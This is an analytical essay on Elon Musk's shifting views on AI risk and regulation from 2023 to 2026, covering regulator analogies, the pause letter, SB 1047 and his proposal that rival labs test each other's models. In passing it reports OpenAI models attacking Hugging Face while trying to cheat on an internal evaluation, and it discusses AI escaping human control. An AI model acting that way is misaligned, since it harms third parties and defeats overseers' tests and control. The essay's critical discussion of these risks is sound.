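The aviation analogy is weakest for the danger that worried Musk most. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules in response. If the first AI catastrophe ended civilization, nobody could learn from it. A regulator could still learn from smaller failures, such as fraud or the break-ins during testing, and some of those lessons might apply to larger ones. That is a good reason to have a regulator, though a more modest one than Musk gave.

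Nuclear power, his other comparison, may be a better precedent in one respect. Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called it the only modern case in which government policy came before business applications. The American government controlled nuclear materials before any company could sell electricity from a reactor. With AI the companies came first, and ChatGPT already had about 100 million users when Musk spoke. Inspectors can also count fuel rods and weigh uranium, but they can't track copies of an AI model this way.

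Musk's "a little bit" is also hard to reconcile with his examples. Medicines usually spend years in human trials, while OpenAI released GPT-4 15 weeks after ChatGPT. A regulator as strict as the one for medicine would have slowed AI greatly. That might be justified for a technology that could end civilization, but it would be a large sacrifice, and Musk did not ask his audience to accept it.

At a forum in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the UAE, which hosts the summit, warned governments against overregulating AI. He said they risked repeating the mistake of the Ottoman Empire, which in his account declined after refusing the printing press (Hetzner, 2023).

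### One civilization or several

In the same session, Musk warned against world government. *Elon Musk says 'single world government' could lead to end of civilization* (Fox Business, 2023) quotes him as worrying about "too much cooperation between governments". He said that if humanity became too much of a single civilization, all of it might collapse at once. As an example, he said Islam was rising while Rome was falling, so the caliphate preserved knowledge that might otherwise have disappeared.

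The dates are off, since the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century and the first caliphate began in the seventh. Scholars in Baghdad also got many of their Greek texts from the eastern empire, which was still standing, so the knowledge survived partly because separate civilizations were in contact. Musk's general point is still sound, because several independent societies are less likely to all fail than a single one is.

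This doesn't rule out regulating AI across borders. Nearly every country follows common aviation standards set through a United Nations agency, but national authorities such as the FAA enforce them, so the system doesn't require a world government. Countries could agree on minimum tests for AI in the same way and keep their own regulators. Musk's warning could even support this approach, because a single global agency with a bad test would apply it everywhere.

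The reasoning conflicts because separate civilizations protect humanity only when a disaster stays where it starts, as the fall of Rome more or less did, and the AI that Musk feared would not stay in the country that built it. More independent developers would then mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of ten developers had a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the total risk would be nearly 10 percent. Diversity would therefore make a global catastrophe more likely, unless all ten followed the same safety rules.

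No published account has Musk connecting the two subjects, and Modern Diplomacy printed both without comment. Yet his July 2017 argument about competition requires a regulator that covers every competitor, and by 2023 the competitors included companies in more than one country. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that Altman asked for something closer to that in June 2026, when he urged G7 leaders to set global standards for deploying AI, although the G7 does not include China.

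## Musk's statements on AI risk and regulation from March 2023 to 2026

Five weeks after the second Dubai session, Musk signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a much stronger measure than a regulator. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the letter on 22 March 2023, and more than 1,000 others signed it. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the letter's statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

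Musk had registered his own AI laboratory, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter came out. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he launched it in July, within the six months he had asked for. This was consistent with the letter, which covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, and xAI had none. But a pause at that level would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer caught up, so it was reasonable to wonder about his motives.

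Kyle Kosic, who joined xAI from OpenAI, gave a different reason for starting the company. He thought the biggest danger was that a couple of companies would monopolise AI. That is a coherent reason to start a competitor, but doing so works against the letter's call for a pause, because a pause is harder to agree on when more companies are involved.

In November 2023 Musk talked with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, at an event in London. He had predicted a universal basic income in 2017, but now he predicted a "universal high income", in which AI and robots would make everyone well off without work because everyone would have access to the technology. Access alone would not give people an income, since nobody can earn a living by selling an AI's work to neighbours who have the same AI. Somebody would have to share out what the machines produce, and in Taylor's account Musk does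 not say who would do this or why. Musk was still worried about safety and compared AI to a genie that grants wishes that turn out badly. He accepted that developers would find a "referee" annoying but thought it would be good to have one.

The following August, Musk backed California's SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Musk wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Musk's support is the best evidence that he meant what he said about regulation, because the bill would have applied to xAI as well as its rivals.

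### The February 2025 summit session

Musk next spoke to the summit on 13 February 2025, again by video, in an interview with Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister. The National's *Elon Musk says America should 'mind its own business'* counts two earlier appearances, so he did not speak in 2024. He does not seem to have spoken at the 2026 summit either.

Much of the conversation was about the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting project, which Musk was then leading. He wanted to "delete entire agencies", and compared them to weeds that grow back unless pulled out by the roots. He thought the government could cut spending by $1 trillion or more. He also complained that in America "everything is illegal, and nothing is permitted".

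Musk's remarks on AI mainly promoted Grok 3, xAI's next model. He called it "scary smart" and said it found solutions that were not obvious, according to Saseendran (2025), in *Elon Musk asks US to ‘delete all agencies, mind its own business’*. He expected its release in about two weeks and hoped that no other AI would ever be better than Grok again. xAI released it four days later, sooner than he had predicted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Grok 3 on the best-known public ranking of chat models before the end of March.

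Musk then returned to abundance. He said that humanoid robots directed by what he called "deep intelligence" could give people "quasi-infinite products and services". He predicted that nothing would limit the number of robots, that money might stop meaning anything, and that there would be a universal high income. The last two predictions are hard to reconcile, since a high income is worth having only if money still buys things that are scarce. Some things would still be scarce, because robots need metal and electricity. Musk himself urged governments in 2026 to find new sources of energy for data centres. By October 2026 he was predicting that people would measure value in physical quantities such as power and mass once ordinary money failed, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese report of a podcast interview. That amounts to a currency backed by energy, which implies that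 energy would still be limited.

He also attacked OpenAI, as he had in 2023. Three days earlier he had led a $97.4 billion bid for it, which Sam Altman rejected. Musk compared OpenAI to a non-profit founded to save the Amazon rainforest that became a lumber company and cut down the trees. He told Al Olama that he had provided all of OpenAI's funding at the beginning. By OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million in total, while other donors gave more than $90 million. His main objection was that OpenAI planned to get rid of its non-profit altogether, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if it dropped the plan. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, the non-profit kept formal control and a stake of about a quarter.

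Salina Post's *Musk to world leaders* (2025), an Associated Press report, quotes Musk describing a new danger, that an AI designed for "diversity at all costs" could decide that too many men were in power "and execute them". The underlying argument is old and respectable. A system that pursues one goal without limit will sacrifice everything its designers forgot to mention, as the investment AI did when it started a war in Musk's earlier story. But the danger in his example comes from "at all costs", not from diversity. An AI told to cut government spending at all costs could be just as lethal. By picking a goal he already disliked, Musk made a general problem of AI design sound like a fault of his political opponents, and a listener could easily have concluded that an AI without such a goal would be safe.

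None of the three reports mentions Musk asking for AI regulation. Asking for it would have been awkward, because an AI regulator is an agency and he had come to talk about deleting agencies. That month, the job cuts reached the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which lost several of the people who assess self-driving cars. In 2023, he had offered this kind of regulator, among others, as a model for AI.

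### Rivals as inspectors

By 2026 Musk wanted safety checks again, but he wanted AI companies to carry them out. In an interview with The Economist published on 23 July, he proposed that the leading companies discuss safety on a call every few weeks and give their rivals a week or two with each new model before releasing it. The government would act only if somebody reported a problem that the developer was not fixing. He reasoned that officials without deep technical knowledge would find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a model was ready (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

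Governments can hire people who do have that knowledge. Musk's company xAI had already agreed in May, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In July Musk also endorsed a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body that would test the most advanced models before deployment (Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*). Hassabis modeled the body on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry, so an AI version with similar powers would be far stronger than a regular call between rivals.

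On 1 September, Musk sounded much less interested in safety checks when he spoke by video to a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Asked by the White House adviser Michael Kratsios what foreign governments should do, he said new things "must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), and criticised the European Union for doing the reverse. Hassabis asked the same meeting to set up safety tests for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

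In 2023 Musk had held up America's rules for new airliners as a model for regulating AI. Those rules can fairly be described as "default illegal", so the two positions are hard to reconcile. He may have been thinking of rockets and cars, since Kratsios had asked about innovation in general, but he makes no exception for AI in the published quotations. The remark fits better with his July proposal, which would make releasing an AI model legal by default unless a rival company raised the alarm.

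Less than two weeks later he seemed to change his mind again. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. "Dario is right," Musk replied on X. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported this as support for the slowdown, which was the natural reading at the time.

At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September, Musk explained that his agreement with Amodei was about how serious the danger was and did not extend to any particular plan for dealing with it. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (李) gives an abridged transcript in Chinese, in which Musk returns to the idea of testing by rivals. Each company would open its model to the others through an ordinary software connection, and they would run their own safety tests on it. Logs would show whether a tester was trying to copy the model. Musk wanted Chinese companies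 to take part as well. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports this proposal alongside experts' doubts that the two governments would reach any sweeping deal that month. Musk acknowledged that Congress might create a regulator at some point.

His argument for outside testers is good. Developers who write their own tests tend to train models that pass them and stop seeing their own mistakes. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. Something similar worked on a small scale in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models and published what they found.

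A company reviewing a rival's model could also exaggerate a fault to delay its launch, or overlook one in the hope that the rival would return the favour. Musk's precedent, the film industry's rating system, doesn't help much because American studios set up a joint office to rate films instead of rating each other's. The ratings also leave a studio free to show almost anything, which is tolerable for films but would not be for a model that can attack a power grid.

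The timing is a bigger problem. Musk's main example of the danger was from that July, when OpenAI models trying to cheat on an internal evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Rivals who saw a model in the last week or two before launch would have been too late to prevent the attack, as would a regulator that examined only finished products.

According to The Times of Israel, Amodei had said Anthropic would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether it followed its safety practices. He called on other companies to do the same, and Altman promised similar oversight. Evaluators with that access might notice a break-in during testing, which rivals who see only the finished model could not.

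Musk told The Economist that he wanted to start immediately. An obvious first step was for xAI to join the Frontier Model Forum, since it was not a member when he gave the interview. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through the forum, although they do not give each other unreleased models.

### Building what he warns about

Musk told The Economist that AI would probably be smarter than people in about five years, and that people were unlikely to still be in charge in ten. When his interviewer asked whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent, he did not dispute it. She then asked whether he would board a rocket with that chance of blowing up. According to 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, he said he would and added that all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely.

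The rocket is a poor comparison because its passengers choose to risk their own lives. No one could opt out of the risk in Musk's scenario, and billions of people have no say in what AI companies build.

凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reported that Musk, speaking at the All-In Summit, mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for saying that their technology had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but Altman had just said that OpenAI would not do so in 2026, partly for safety reasons. The criticism also applied to Musk, since SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was already trading on the Nasdaq, and his own estimate of the risk was at least as high.

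Musk has answered the charge in much the same way each time, saying that AI is coming whatever he does, so he can either watch or take part, and that by taking part he may be able to steer it. He said this to The Economist in July, and again in October to his biographer Walter Isaacson, who had asked why he went from calling for a pause to building large models himself.

Much of this is sound. A company that stopped alone would probably fall behind, and it is not hypocritical to compete under the present rules while asking for better ones, as Musk did when he ran xAI and supported SB 1047. But the argument only excuses Musk for not stopping alone. In September 2026 Amodei was proposing that companies slow down together, Altman publicly agreed with him, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help. Such an agreement might well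 have failed, because Trump opposed slowing down and China was not involved. Musk's support would still have made it more likely, but he agreed only with the diagnosis.

In August Musk had argued more bluntly for taking part. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, and Musk told its staff that AI would inevitably escape human control, so his company had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control the result, it makes no difference who gets there first. That goes a little too far, because the builder of an uncontrollable AI might still give it good values before losing control, just as parents influence what kind of adults their children become. But to justify joining the race this way, Musk needs some reason to think xAI would do this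 better than its rivals, and by enough to make up for the extra competition it creates.

Musk's reason is that an AI should seek the truth and be curious about the universe, because it would then find humanity interesting and want to keep it around. He also thinks that training a model to accept contradictions could drive it mad, citing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has to deliver the crew to their destination and hide the mission's purpose from them, and in Musk's telling it does both by delivering them dead. Honesty is surely a good thing to train for. Curiosity is less reassuring, because people's curiosity about mice has led them to harm mice. An AI that sought knowledge above everything else would have the same flaw as the one in his diversity example.

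Grok's record doesn't suggest that xAI has solved the problem. In July 2025, after the company instructed the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. Within days, users noticed that its successor, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, which conflicts with the aim of seeking the truth.
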